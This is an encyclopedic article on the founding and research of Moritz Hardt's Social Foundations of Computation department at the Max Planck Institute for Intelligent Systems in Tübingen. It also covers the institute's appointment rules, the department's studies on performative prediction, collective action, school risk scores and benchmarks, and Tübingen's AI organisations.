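# The founding of Moritz Hardt's Social Foundations of Computation department at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Tübingen

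## How did Moritz Hardt come to found a department in Tübingen?

Social Foundations of Computation is a research department at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems (MPI-IS) in Tübingen, Germany. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt founded it after the Max Planck Society, a publicly funded German organisation for basic research, appointed him a director of the institute in 2021. He came from the University of California, Berkeley, starting part-time in July 2021 and full-time in January 2022. His department studies machine learning, in which computers learn patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules, and how it affects people and responds to them. Hardt was already known for his work on algorithmic fairness, the study of how automated decisions treat different people and groups, and how to define and correct unfair treatment.

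### The post of Max Planck director

The Max Planck Society began in Göttingen in February 1948 as the successor to the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, to carry out basic research outside the universities. Germany's federal government and its states fund it equally. Its 2024 budget was 2.2 billion euros, according to its short self-portrait, *Insight must precede application*. In *Facts and Figures*, the Society describes itself as a non-profit association under private law, with 84 institutes and research facilities at the start of 2024. It is not a state agency despite its public funding, and its highest decision-making body is a Senate whose members come from academic and public life.

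Each Max Planck institute consists of departments, each headed by a single director. The Society plans its research around outstanding individuals, a practice it calls the Harnack principle after Adolf von Harnack, the first president of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society. According to *Evaluation* (2019), the Society takes up a subject only if it can recruit one of the world's leading researchers in it, and may drop the subject when that researcher retires. The department closes at that point too. According to *Director at Max Planck*, the Society then generally reopens it for a new director with a different programme. So a new Max Planck director ordinarily founds a department. This would be much rarer at a university, because a university department has many professors and outlasts them all.

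The Society's 2019 brochure also describes how directors are chosen. A committee of Max Planck scientists and outside experts examines the research plan for the post, asks whether the field suits a Max Planck institute, and settles on a candidate. It then collects 10 to 15 written references from scientists elsewhere. If these and the committee's own assessment leave no doubt, the proposal goes to the relevant Section, one of three bodies that group the Society's senior scientists by subject. (The Chemistry, Physics and Technology Section covers computer science and artificial intelligence, according to the Max Planck Society's description of its organisational structure.) If the debate there is favourable, the President negotiates with the candidate, the Senate considers the appointment twice, and the President makes the appointment. The committee does not draw up a ranked shortlist, and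 if a candidate fails to convince, the search starts again.

An institute's current directors may suggest candidates but have no part in the procedure after that. Under these rules, Hardt's future colleagues in Tübingen could have done no more than suggest him.

The rules also favour new subjects over old ones. The Max Planck Society's *Regeln zum Berufungsverfahren* (2000) asked for a worldwide survey of possible candidates and for every proposal to explain what new scientific emphasis the appointment would bring. An institute that wants to replace a retiring director and continue the same line of research has to give special reasons.

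MPI-IS was looking for directors three years before Hardt's appointment. The Max Planck Society's *Call for nominations 2018* (2018) lists both of the institute's sites, Tübingen and Stuttgart, among those with posts to fill, and includes machine learning, computer science and artificial intelligence among the fields of interest. The Society wanted scientific excellence and an innovative programme rather than seniority, and its committees were to read each nominee's three to five best publications. These criteria left room for someone like Hardt, who was ten years past his doctorate when he took up the post, but the call may have had nothing to do with his appointment.

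A Max Planck directorship is close in rank to an American professorship. *Karriere am MPI*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, equates a director with a full professor at a US university, and the leader of an independent research group with an associate professor. *Expressions of interest or nominations for a position as a Director*, from the Max Planck Institute of Biochemistry, likens the post to a tenured full professorship spent entirely on research.

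Regular faculty teach the vast majority of courses in Hardt's old department at Berkeley, according to the university's guide for 2019–20, *Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences* (2019). A Max Planck institute has no curriculum to cover, which affects both how a director spends the week and whom the institute can hire. While a university has to find people to teach particular subjects, the Max Planck Society can appoint someone whose field falls between disciplines, such as Hardt.

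A Max Planck director also gets long-term core funding with the job, whereas professors at American research universities usually have to win grants to pay their doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. The amount varies by institute. The Max Planck Institute for Comparative Public Law and International Law, for example, offers its next director a permanent budget for six to eight doctoral and five postdoctoral researchers (*Nominations and Self-Nominations Sought for the Position of Director*, 2026). The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems expected Hardt's department to be larger, growing to about two dozen scientists, according to its press release on his appointment, *Social perspective on computer science at the center of research*.

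Directors choose their own research questions, and they can do so in large part because their budget is secure. Iyad Rahwan, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, says on the Society's recruitment page that guaranteed money spares a scientist from chasing fashionable topics to get funding. The page is meant to attract candidates, so it is unlikely to include complaints, but his point about incentives is sound, because a researcher who depends on grants has to persuade a panel that a question matters before starting work on it.

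The freedom has some limits. Outside scientists review each institute's research every two years. Directorships run for a fixed term, normally seven years, under the Max Planck Society's *Rules of Procedure for the Assignment of Directorship* (1974). The Society renews them for another seven years by default, unless it sees grounds for an investigation, and a director who loses the post keeps a position and the resources to work. If the ordinary term applies to Hardt, his first renewal comes up around 2028.

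### From Princeton to Berkeley

Hardt received his doctorate in computer science from Princeton University in 2011, with a dissertation on privacy and fairness in the classification of sensitive data. He came to the subject through differential privacy, a mathematical standard for analysing personal data. It requires that adding or removing any one person's record change the probability of any result by no more than a small, fixed factor. This limits what an analysis can reveal about a person, but it does not determine whether decisions based on the analysis treat that person fairly. Hardt told the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that his work on differential privacy made him see that privacy was one of many questions computer scientists had ignored for decades.

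He went from Princeton to IBM Research Almaden in California, where he worked on the algorithmic principles of machine learning. He then moved to Google and joined a group called Foundations of Applied Machine Learning. According to NCWIT's *Moritz Hardt*, a biography from those years, he aimed to develop theory and algorithms that would make machine learning more reliable, transparent and effective in practice. He worked at Google full-time from 2015 to 2017, then joined Berkeley's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences.

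The study of fairness grew up around him in the same period. By the institute's account the topic had little or no support among computer scientists when Hardt began his doctoral work, and became central to machine learning research only around 2016. He helped to organise the field as well as contributing to it: he co-founded the Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning, as the Simons Foundation notes in *Moritz Hardt, Ph.D*. (The institute's press release has it as a conference.)

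He also co-wrote two textbooks. He wrote *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a general introduction to machine learning, with Benjamin Recht, a colleague in his Berkeley department. Princeton University Press published it in 2022. MIT Press published *Fairness and Machine Learning: Limitations and Opportunities*, written with Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, in 2023, a year later than the institute had expected when it announced his appointment. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes it in *Algorithmic Fairness* as the first textbook dedicated to the subject, on which there were thousands of papers by then.

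Sources disagree about Hardt's rank at Berkeley. The institute's 2021 press release called him an assistant professor, which in the American system is usually the rank before tenure. Hardt writes on his website that he was an associate professor, as do the Simons Foundation and the Max Planck Society in its profile *Prof. Moritz Hardt, Ph.D*. UC Berkeley's guide listed him as an assistant professor in 2019–20, at least a year before he started in Tübingen. A later promotion at Berkeley would explain the disagreement and mean that the press release was out of date, but the guide is too early to confirm one. Either way, the new post was a promotion, since MPI-IS considers a director equal to a full professor.

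Hardt kept ties to industry after leaving Google. On his website, he discloses that he spent 20 per cent of his time consulting for Google from 2017 to 2019 and for Twitter from 2019 to 2021. He also discloses unrestricted research gifts from Twitter in 2019 and 2020, which Berkeley administered, and lists grubel, a company he co-founded in 2026 while a Max Planck director.

### The appointment

Hardt became a director on 1 July 2021, initially alongside his main job (*im Nebenamt*), according to *Moritz Hardt zum Direktor ans MPI-IS berufen* by Cyber Valley, a research partnership to which MPI-IS belongs. The institute announced the appointment on 11 October 2021. By then the department's first group leader, Celestine Mendler-Dünner, was already working in Tübingen. She had worked with Hardt at Berkeley and helped shape the department's direction. Hardt began working full-time at the department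 in January 2022.

For this reason some sources date the founding to 2021 and others to 2022. In 2021 the department had a director, a name, a research plan and a first group leader, but its director did not yet work there full-time. The better date for the legal and administrative start is 2021, while 2022 is better for measuring how long the department has been fully at work.

The Max Planck Society described Hardt's appointment as a way to strengthen basic research within computer science, with social norms and values as part of the subject. The institute was already strong in machine learning, robotics and physical systems, and in its press release it presented the new department as extending that work towards a social perspective on computer science. Bernhard Schölkopf, then the institute's managing director, praised Hardt for fundamental mathematical and algorithmic contributions to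 the question of how machine learning methods interact with society. Many scholars in law, sociology and philosophy were writing about algorithms and society by 2021, but Hardt could study the same problems with the mathematical tools that the institute's other researchers used.

Hardt explained his reasons for founding the department by telling the institute that "computer science had neglected society." He said that even in 2021, researchers often treated social problems as a consequence of technology rather than as a central object of research. He wanted to develop computational methods that rested on social foundations from the outset, rather than study only isolated side effects of technology.

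He also told the institute that, as a director, he wanted to help other scientists take up forward-looking questions that he considered "underappreciated". It is unclear which questions he meant, but the less established parts of his programme, such as the mathematical modelling of social behaviour and the way scientific communities build their datasets, are likelier candidates than fairness, which the same press release describes as an active field drawing ever more attention. The aim fits the post, because a director with a permanent budget can hire people to work on a question before it becomes popular, while an assistant or associate professor with grants to win has much less room to do so.

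These reasons for taking up the work in Tübingen come from a press release, where an employer and a new recruit can be expected to speak well of each other. Neither Hardt nor the institute said in the release why he left Berkeley.

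## What was the department founded to study, and what has it studied since?

The department began with a claim about computer science as a whole. In its 2021 announcement, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems wrote that Hardt's research should help to treat computer science "from the ground up as a social science". The announcement set out four areas of research:

- applying machine learning in social and economic settings;
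- describing social behaviour in mathematical models;
- examining the validity and reliability of statistical methods, and how scientific communities build their datasets;
- pursuing normative goals, in particular by expressing values and norms mathematically.

The department's current mission statement, *Scientific foundations for machine learning in the social world* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), makes a smaller claim about the discipline. It omits the phrase "social science" and the "paradigm shift" of 2021, and it describes foundations for "machine learning and artificial intelligence in the social world" rather than for computation in general, as the earlier text did. It still includes norms, and adds how machine learning distributes resources and opportunity, as well as tools to evaluate "and possibly contest" algorithmic systems. This mission is easier to fulfill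 because the department can study machine learning in society without persuading other computer scientists that they are social scientists.

### Predictions that change their own outcome

Work on mathematical models of social behaviour started before the move to Tübingen. In 2020 Hardt, Celestine Mendler-Dünner, Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic introduced performative prediction, the study of predictions that change the outcomes they predict. According to *Social Prediction*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the economist Oskar Morgenstern described this problem in economic forecasting nearly a century ago. The institute gives the example of a video platform that orders videos by predicted watch time. A video with a high prediction appears near the top of the page, so people are more likely to watch it.

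Textbook machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed source. In performative prediction the data depend on the model in use. Let θ stand for the model, D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using it, and ℓ(θ; z) for its loss, or error, on a data point z. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own use brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(θ; z), with z from D(θ)

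A model is performatively stable if, on the data it has produced, no other model would have a lower average loss. Retraining a stable model on these data gives the same model back.

Suppose average watch time is 10 minutes plus half the predicted time, and each time the platform retrains, it predicts the last average it observed. It first predicts 0, and people watch for 10 minutes. It then predicts 10, and they watch for 15. A prediction of 15 leads to 17.5. The predictions approach 20, the stable point, where prediction and outcome agree (10 plus half of 20 is 20).

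Retraining settles here because viewers respond only weakly to the prediction. If each predicted minute added a minute and a half of viewing, the predictions would run 0, 10, 25, 47.5 and keep growing. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) state in *Performative Prediction* that, in general, retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. ε measures how far the data can shift when the model changes, γ measures how strongly the loss curves around its minimum, and β measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the data. With squared error, the watch-time example has γ/β = 1 and ε = ½ if all watch times shift together with the average.

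A later survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), points out that the theorem's guarantee holds only if the loss is both strongly convex (bowl-shaped) and smooth. The losses used to train large neural networks are generally not convex, so the theorem does not cover the models that most big platforms run.

A stable model also may not be the best one. If watch times became more erratic as predictions rose, a prediction somewhat below 20 would have a lower performative risk, though retraining would still end at 20. A prediction may also be perfectly accurate because the platform has influenced viewers. Those who would have watched for 10 minutes at a prediction of 0 now watch for 20. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore distinguish learning, in which a model picks up existing patterns, from steering, in which it moves people towards an outcome.

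Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner developed a measure of a platform's power to steer people, which they call performative power. Mendler-Dünner, Hardt and a third co-author then measured it for online search, using a browser extension that made small random changes to the arrangement of participants' search results and recorded their clicks. The European Commission's Google Shopping case inspired the study, according to *Digital Platforms, Power and Work*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The institute hopes that competition investigators will use similar experiments.

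### What users can do to a platform

People who use a platform also have some power over it, because its algorithms learn from their data. One person's data make almost no difference to a large model, but a group can influence it by coordinating. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) worked out how large the group has to be.

In their basic strategy, members add an unusual signal to their data, such as a rare character in a résumé, and attach the label they want the model to associate with it. The model then learns to give that label to anything with the signal. This works if members outnumber the other people whose data happen to contain the signal. Let α be the collective's share of the population, ξ the share of ordinary data that already contain the signal, and Δ how much likelier the best competing label is than the desired one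 (at most 1). Against a firm that trains the best possible classifier, the strategy succeeds with probability at least

1 − Δ · ξ · (1 − α)/α

If one résumé in 10,000 already contains the signal, a collective made up of one person in every 1,000 succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time, even with Δ at its maximum.

Hardt and colleagues tested this on 29,783 résumés from a freelancing platform. They trained a small language model on 25,000 of them to predict which of ten IT skills each freelancer had, and repeated the training more than 2,000 times with collectives of different sizes. The signal was a small dash after every 20 words. When members could change both the text and the label of their résumés, they controlled the model's output by altering less than 0.5 per cent of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés.

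However, freelancers may not be able to change the labels. When members changed only their text, the collective needed about 10 per cent of the résumés that already had the target skill, or between 1 and 5 per cent of the whole dataset. This got the skill onto the model's list of predictions but did not reliably make it the top one. In August 2024 Hardt and colleagues corrected the part of the theory about suboptimal classifiers.

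The experiment shows that a platform's model is easy to influence if enough people cooperate, but no freelancers took part. The researchers edited the résumés themselves, and every simulated member followed the instructions. Real groups make mistakes, which *Sync or Sink* (2025) studies by having some members use the wrong character or put it in the wrong place.

People also have a reason to let others do the work. In a simple model by Hardt and colleagues, people who don't join still get a fraction γ of the benefit, so joining is worthwhile only when the benefit exceeds the cost of joining divided by 1 − γ. If outsiders get half the benefit, the benefit must be more than twice the cost.

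Free-riding is a bigger problem on delivery platforms. Drivers for the American company DoorDash ran a campaign called DeclineNow, in which they turned down low-paying orders so that the platform would offer them again at slightly higher pay. Dorothee Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner modelled the campaign in 2024 and found that workers always gain on average, but that individual drivers benefit from taking part only when there are few surplus drivers. When there are too many, those who keep accepting orders do better. In *Contesting Algorithmic Systems*, the department suggests that workers organise in shifts to reduce the surplus.

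### Schools, resources and fairness

The department tested a public prediction system used in Wisconsin schools. In 2012 the state's Department of Public Instruction launched an early warning system that scored pupils in grades 5 to 8 on their chance of finishing high school on time. It used more than 40 facts about each pupil and their school, and sorted pupils into low, moderate and high risk. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) examined about 215,000 pupils whose outcomes were known in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. They published the final version at a conference on fairness and accountability in June 2025.

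The system ranked pupils well. Nearly 97 per cent of those in the low-risk group graduated on time, against 83 per cent at moderate risk and fewer than 70 per cent at high risk. But among pupils whose real chance of graduating was 80 per cent, White pupils had scores of around 0.35 and non-White pupils around 0.6. A lower score meant a higher predicted risk, so a school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would have reached these White pupils before non-White pupils with the same chance of graduating.

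A school that receives an early warning about a pupil is supposed to step in and prevent the predicted outcome. Perdomo and colleagues tested whether this happened by comparing pupils just above and just below the cut-off for the high-risk label. These pupils are nearly alike, so a jump in the graduation rate at the cut-off should come from the label and whatever help followed it. Among 1,888 pupils near the cut-off, the high-risk label was associated with a graduation rate 4.8 percentage points higher, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of −2 to 11.6 points.

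The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems states on its website that the system "showed no effect". That claim is too strong, because the data are compatible with no effect but also with a rise of 10 points, which would be a great success for a school programme. The estimate also applies only to pupils near the cut-off, so it is weak evidence about the effect on those at the highest risk.

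The study also cannot show whether the predictions were at fault, because even accurate scores would have had no effect if schools did not act on them. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), schools received no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what help pupils got.

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed individual scores at all. They trained one model on everything known about each pupil and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size and local income. They then compared the 11 per cent of pupils that each model rated at highest risk, out of about 40,000 not used to train either model. Of the pupils chosen with individual data, 61 per cent graduated on time, compared with 68 per cent of those chosen by school and district.

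Both groups therefore have plenty of room for improvement, and help that raises a pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points would produce as many extra graduates in one group as in the other. Targeting schools is also cheaper, and the state can help them by reducing class sizes or improving buildings. Perdomo told The Markup in 2023 that targeting schools was "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

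The argument depends on the help working equally well in both groups. The researchers found no sign of large differences between the subgroups they could check, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out moderate ones. Their method also overlooks struggling pupils at good schools. About 10 per cent of the test pupils had less than a 90 per cent chance of graduating according to the individual model, but the school-level one missed them. Perdomo and colleagues accept this drawback because, they argue, such schools have more staff time to spare. They also warn against applying the result to places unlike Wisconsin, where rich and poor pupils largely attend different schools.

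Ali Shirali, Rediet Abebe and Hardt turned the finding into a general model in 2024. According to *Publications*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, they showed that individual predictions beat school or neighbourhood averages only when inequality between those units is low and the budget for help is high.

The department has also continued to work on values and norms. André Cruz and Hardt ran thousands of evaluations of methods for equalising a model's error rates across groups. They found that training the model as usual and then adjusting the decision threshold for each group, one of the oldest and simplest methods, did at least as well as every other method they could test. Department researchers also compared a policy that helps the worst-off first, based on the ideas of the philosopher John Rawls, with a utilitarian policy that seeks the largest total welfare. They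 found that the Rawlsian policy can do surprisingly well on total welfare in the long run.

### The science of benchmarks

Benchmarks, the shared tests on which researchers score and rank models, have become one of the department's main research topics, though the 2021 announcement did not mention them. They fit the founding interest in statistical validity and in how scientific communities build datasets. They are also a social subject, because thousands of researchers compete on the same test and adapt to it.

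In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, test data should be locked away, because people who keep checking their results against it will end up fitting their models to it. Machine learning researchers put the test data on the internet instead, yet the resulting model rankings held up. Olawale Salaudeen and Hardt built ImageNot, a dataset that matches the image benchmark ImageNet in scale and number of classes but is otherwise as different as possible. The department reports in *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that the main models of the ImageNet era ranked in the same order on both datasets. Their accuracy scores did not carry over, so Hardt sees ranking models as the real use of benchmarks.

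Language models are harder to rank because developers train them on huge and often secret collections of text, some of which include more material that resembles a given test. A weaker model may then score higher because it has had more practice. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave every model the same practice before testing. They trained each of 61 models, from six families, separately on the practice material for each of 24 benchmarks, and then ran the tests.

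They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. After the extra training, the average rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Leaving ties aside, two benchmarks now agreed on which of two models was better about 88 per cent of the time, up from 76 per cent. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and a single underlying factor now explained 86 per cent of the variation in scores.

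This is good evidence that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement between benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about the largest models, because none of the 61 had more than 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks on which training gave odd results, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. The method measures a model's potential after further training, and the researchers acknowledge that someone who wants to use a model without that training still needs to know how it currently performs.

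Other work has made the idea more practical. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar gain in agreement between two mathematics benchmarks without separate training data. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats benchmarking as a game between developers. Under current rules, the game has no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer gains by changing strategy alone. Under mild conditions, tuning every model before the test gives the game exactly one equilibrium, in which the leaderboard ranks models by their underlying quality.

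Hardt collected this research in a book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). In *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview published that October, Quanta Magazine introduced him as the author of a new book on benchmarks. Five years earlier, the institute's introduction of him had focused on his work on privacy and fairness.

The department's research on evaluation matters to AI safety because developers and regulators rely on tests to learn what a model can do, though the department does not call its work AI safety and its mission statement does not use the term. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Hardt found that many reported cases of "emergence", in which an ability seems to appear suddenly in larger models, largely vanish once every model has had the same preparation. Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Hardt studied the use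 of one model to grade another, with a few human labels to correct the grader's bias. They proved that if the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. This seriously limits how far other models can replace human labels in testing the most capable models. Neither study examined whether a model would deceive its testers or misuse its abilities.

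### Is this social science?

Computer scientists were arguing about what their field could contribute to social problems before the department existed. In *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019) responded to critics who thought technical work on fairness left deeper injustices untouched. Abebe and Solon Barocas have both written with Hardt, but this paper is not about his programme. The paper rejects the idea that technology can solve injustice by itself and proposes four modest roles for computing. It can measure a social problem, force people to state exactly what they want a decision to achieve, show the limits of technical solutions, and draw public attention to an old problem.

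Much of the department's work fits these roles. The Wisconsin study measured a problem and showed the limits of a technical answer to it, and performative prediction formalizes an idea that economists had long discussed in words. Abebe and colleagues also warn against mistaking diagnosis for treatment. A similar problem arose in Wisconsin, where the state could identify the pupils at risk but could not show that it had helped them.

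The founding claim goes further than any of these roles, since it would make computer science itself a social science. The department's choice of subjects supports the claim, as do some of its methods, since economists also use cut-off comparisons, randomised experiments and game theory. But Abebe and colleagues point out that sociology and ethnography capture things that computation misses, such as how an organisation actually uses a system, and the department's main studies make little use of them. This left a gap in the Wisconsin study, whose data covered pupils, schools, graduation and log-ins but did not show what staff did after reading a score. Perdomo and colleagues suspected that schools lacked the guidance and resources to turn a warning into help, and wrote that the question would benefit from a closer study of educators at work.

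## Where does the department sit among Tübingen's AI organisations?

Formally, the department belongs only to MPI-IS. Tübingen has three other AI organisations that are easily confused with it: Cyber Valley, the Tübingen AI Center and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen. Many people work in more than one of them. Bernhard Schölkopf, Hardt's fellow director at MPI-IS, helped start Cyber Valley and now helps lead the other two.

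### The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems

MPI-IS grew out of an effort to save the Max Planck Institute for Metals Research in Stuttgart, which dated from 1921. By 2009 that institute had four vacant directorships and an uncertain future. That January its acting director, Joachim Spatz, met Schölkopf at a symposium on autonomous systems in Tübingen, according to MPI-IS's anniversary history, *New name, new orientation*. The computer vision researcher Michael Black and the roboticist Stefan Schaal soon joined their talks about a new institute. On 18 March 2011 the institute took its present name and gained a second site in Tübingen.

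The Max Planck Society announced plans for four departments at each site in *New research emphasis "Intelligent Systems"* (2011). The departments were to study perception, learning and action, using computer science, materials science and biology, and the plan did not mention research on society. The state of Baden-Württemberg promised more than 41 million euros for the project, which included a new building in Tübingen.

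The institute had eight departments in 2021, and Hardt's was to be the ninth. It had seven directors in May 2024, according to its *Board of Directors*, but only four in May 2026. Black, Gisela Schütz and Siegfried Dietrich now have emeritus status, which would account for the difference.

In April 2026 the institute still listed six departments but had only four directors. Christoph Keplinger runs Physical Intelligence as well as his own department, Robotic Materials, because Physical Intelligence's previous head, Metin Sitti, left in 2023. The institute's *Management & Boards* still listed Black as acting director of Perceiving Systems that month. By November he was a vice president at the American game developer Epic Games, according to his Cyber Valley profile.

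These departures have made Hardt's department more important in Tübingen. The Max Planck Society's *Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Tübingen* listed three departments at the site in July 2026: Hardt's, Schölkopf's and Perceiving Systems. Black is emeritus, so Hardt and Schölkopf are the only regular directors there. As the institute's deputy managing director, Hardt also manages the Tübingen site.

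The Stuttgart departments work on the physical side of intelligent systems. Haptic Intelligence, under Katherine Kuchenbecker, studies touch and builds devices that let people feel virtual or distant objects. Robotic Materials develops soft robots and the materials that move them, while Physical Intelligence makes tiny robots that could one day deliver medical treatment inside the body. In Tübingen, Schölkopf's Empirical Inference department studies how to find general patterns and causes in data. Perceiving Systems uses video of real people to create digital humans that can move and act in virtual worlds.

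None of these departments has society as its main subject. In announcing the new department, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reported Hardt's view that every statistical model, prediction or calculation should have a social foundation, especially when a computer makes the decision instead of a person. Schölkopf and Niki Kilbertus have also worked at the institute on fair algorithms for decisions about loans and job applicants, according to the Max Planck Society, but Hardt's appointment gave the subject its own department, with a director and staff. The institute now lists the "societal aspects of artificial intelligence" among the Tübingen site's topics, alongside machine learning, computer vision and control.

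### Cyber Valley

Cyber Valley, a partnership for AI and robotics in the Stuttgart and Tübingen region, started on 15 December 2016 with a ceremony in Stuttgart. According to Cyber Valley's *2016* (2026), the founding members were the Max Planck Society, the state of Baden-Württemberg, the universities of Stuttgart and Tübingen, and seven companies: Amazon, BMW, Bosch, IAV, Mercedes-Benz, Porsche and ZF Friedrichshafen. The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a German organisation for applied research, joined in 2019. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen followed in 2024.

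The state had put more than 370 million euros into the partnership by June 2024, according to Cyber Valley (2024). The partnership's first projects included ten new research groups, ten university chairs and a doctoral school. Cyber Valley GmbH, a company financed by the state and 49 per cent owned by the Max Planck Society, has existed since 2021. It does no research. In October 2024 its 16 permanent employees handled networking, marketing and support for the partners, according to its sustainability report for 2023.

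Hardt's department belongs to Cyber Valley only because MPI-IS does. Cyber Valley's *Moritz Hardt appointed a Director at MPI-IS* mentions no role for Hardt in the partnership itself. Some other teams at the institute have a closer tie. Renate Sachse, for example, came to the Stuttgart site in January 2026 with what Cyber Valley calls an "Independent Cyber Valley Research Group".

### Protests against Cyber Valley

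Cyber Valley met opposition in Tübingen within two years. NoCyberValley, a loose alliance of activists, held its first rally on 6 July 2018 against what it called the sell-out of the city, the university and knowledge, according to the Berliner Gazette's *NoCyberValley*. On 29 November students occupied the Kupferbau, a university lecture hall, and stayed into December.

Their objections extended well beyond AI. The European Students' Union's *BM75* (2018), a resolution supporting the occupation, criticised joint research with Amazon and with firms that develop military technology. It also said that the state and the university were spending on prestige projects while education was underfunded, and that an influx of academics would raise housing costs. The left-wing newspaper junge Welt argued that AI research was suited above all to surveillance and military use, and that Cyber Valley welcomed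 Amazon because of its customer data.

People at the university remember the protest differently. Cyber Valley's anniversary article *2018* (2026) quotes three Tübingen professors and none of the protesters. The ethicist Regina Ammicht Quinn says that the protesters made no concrete demands, but also recalls their main one as "Amazon not in Tübingen!" She found them polite because they moved their sleeping bags aside so she could give a lecture on discrimination by algorithms. Philipp Hennig, a professor of machine learning, arrived to teach and found the building occupied. He admits that he and his colleagues had never tried to tell the town what they were doing, but also thinks people often misunderstood how research funding worked.

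Cyber Valley responded to the protest by starting public events, and it counts a citizens' council on AI and an exhibition at the city museum among the protest's results. In 2019 it also set up a Public Advisory Board, whose members the state's science minister appointed. The board assesses the ethical and social implications of proposals from Cyber Valley research groups before the partnership's research fund approves them, according to the University of Tübingen's *Prof. Dr. Regina Ammicht Quinn elected spokesperson of the advisory board*. At its second meeting, in November 2019, the board recommended that scientists consider possible applications and their effects on society early in their research, Cyber Valley reported.

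The board gave the critics some of the transparency they wanted, but it reviewed grant proposals and could not settle whether Amazon should be in Tübingen or what would happen to rents. Its powers were also modest; Ammicht Quinn says it made recommendations and did not see itself as a "moral control body".

It is unclear how active the board is today. Cyber Valley's page for it, *Public Advisory Board*, was still online in November 2026 but lists no news about it between August 2022 and the anniversary article of March 2026.

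Hardt became a director more than two years after the occupation. His department studies the power of large technology companies, which was one of the protesters' concerns, but neither MPI-IS nor Cyber Valley presented his appointment as a response to the protesters. The advisory board reviews only projects that seek money from the Cyber Valley fund, so it has no say over the department's core research.

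### The Tübingen AI Center

The Tübingen AI Center is a joint research centre of the University of Tübingen and MPI-IS. It opened in 2018 as one of Germany's federally funded competence centres for machine learning. In July 2022 the federal research ministry and the state gave it more secure institutional funding of nearly 20 million euros a year, according to MPI-IS's *Permanent funding for AI competence centers in Germany*.

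"Permanent" may be too strong. A year later Winfried Kretschmann, then head of the state government, said the two governments would each pay ten million euros a year until at least 2028, as Cyber Valley's *National Research Center for AI in Tübingen celebrates inception* reports.

In November 2026 the Tübingen AI Center's *Our team consists of 25 research groups with more than 300 scientists* listed Hardt as one of eight members of the centre's steering committee. Schölkopf, the centre's co-director, and Jonas Geiping also represent MPI-IS on the committee. The other five members come from the university, including its Hertie Institute for AI in Brain Health.

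Hardt's seat gives him a part in running the centre, but his department remains a unit of MPI-IS. He also helps the centre recruit by advertising its professorships on his website. They come with a permanently reduced teaching load and substantial research funding, which gives university professors conditions close to those of a Max Planck director.

### The ELLIS Institute and the AI safety groups

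ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, is a network of AI researchers that Schölkopf and others founded in 2018. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen is a separate non-profit company with its own scientists. Hardt is an ELLIS Fellow, which is a title in the network and not a job at the institute.

The private Hector Foundation agreed in January 2022 to give the new ELLIS Institute Tübingen 100 million euros over ten years. The state added 25 million, according to Cyber Valley's *First ELLIS Institute in Tübingen gets go-ahead*. The institute started in the summer of 2023, and its first four group leaders joined that autumn. It planned to recruit up to 15, according to the Tübingen AI Center's *First Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen gGmbH as Hector-Endowed Fellows*. It officially opened in June 2024 and had 13 research groups by 2026.

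Social Foundations of Computation is not one of the 13. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's website has a profile of Hardt, but describes him only as a director at MPI-IS. The links between the department and the institute are personal. Celestine Mendler-Dünner, the department's first group leader, and Rediet Abebe, a co-author of Hardt's, now run groups at the institute.

Most of the ELLIS Institute's group leaders are also affiliated with MPI-IS or the Tübingen AI Center, so the same group can appear on all three websites. Mendler-Dünner, for instance, leads her group at the ELLIS Institute and is affiliated with both of the others, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *AI Algorithms and their Impact on Society*. Such an affiliation connects a scientist to a second employer or centre but does not make the scientist's group part of a Max Planck department.

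The same is true of Tübingen's AI safety researchers. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen names AI safety as one of its research areas, and three of its groups have safety or alignment in their names:

- AI Safety and Alignment, led by Maksym Andriushchenko;
- Cooperative Machine Intelligence for People-Aligned Safe Systems, led by Sahar Abdelnabi;
- Safety- and Efficiency-aligned Learning, led by Geiping.

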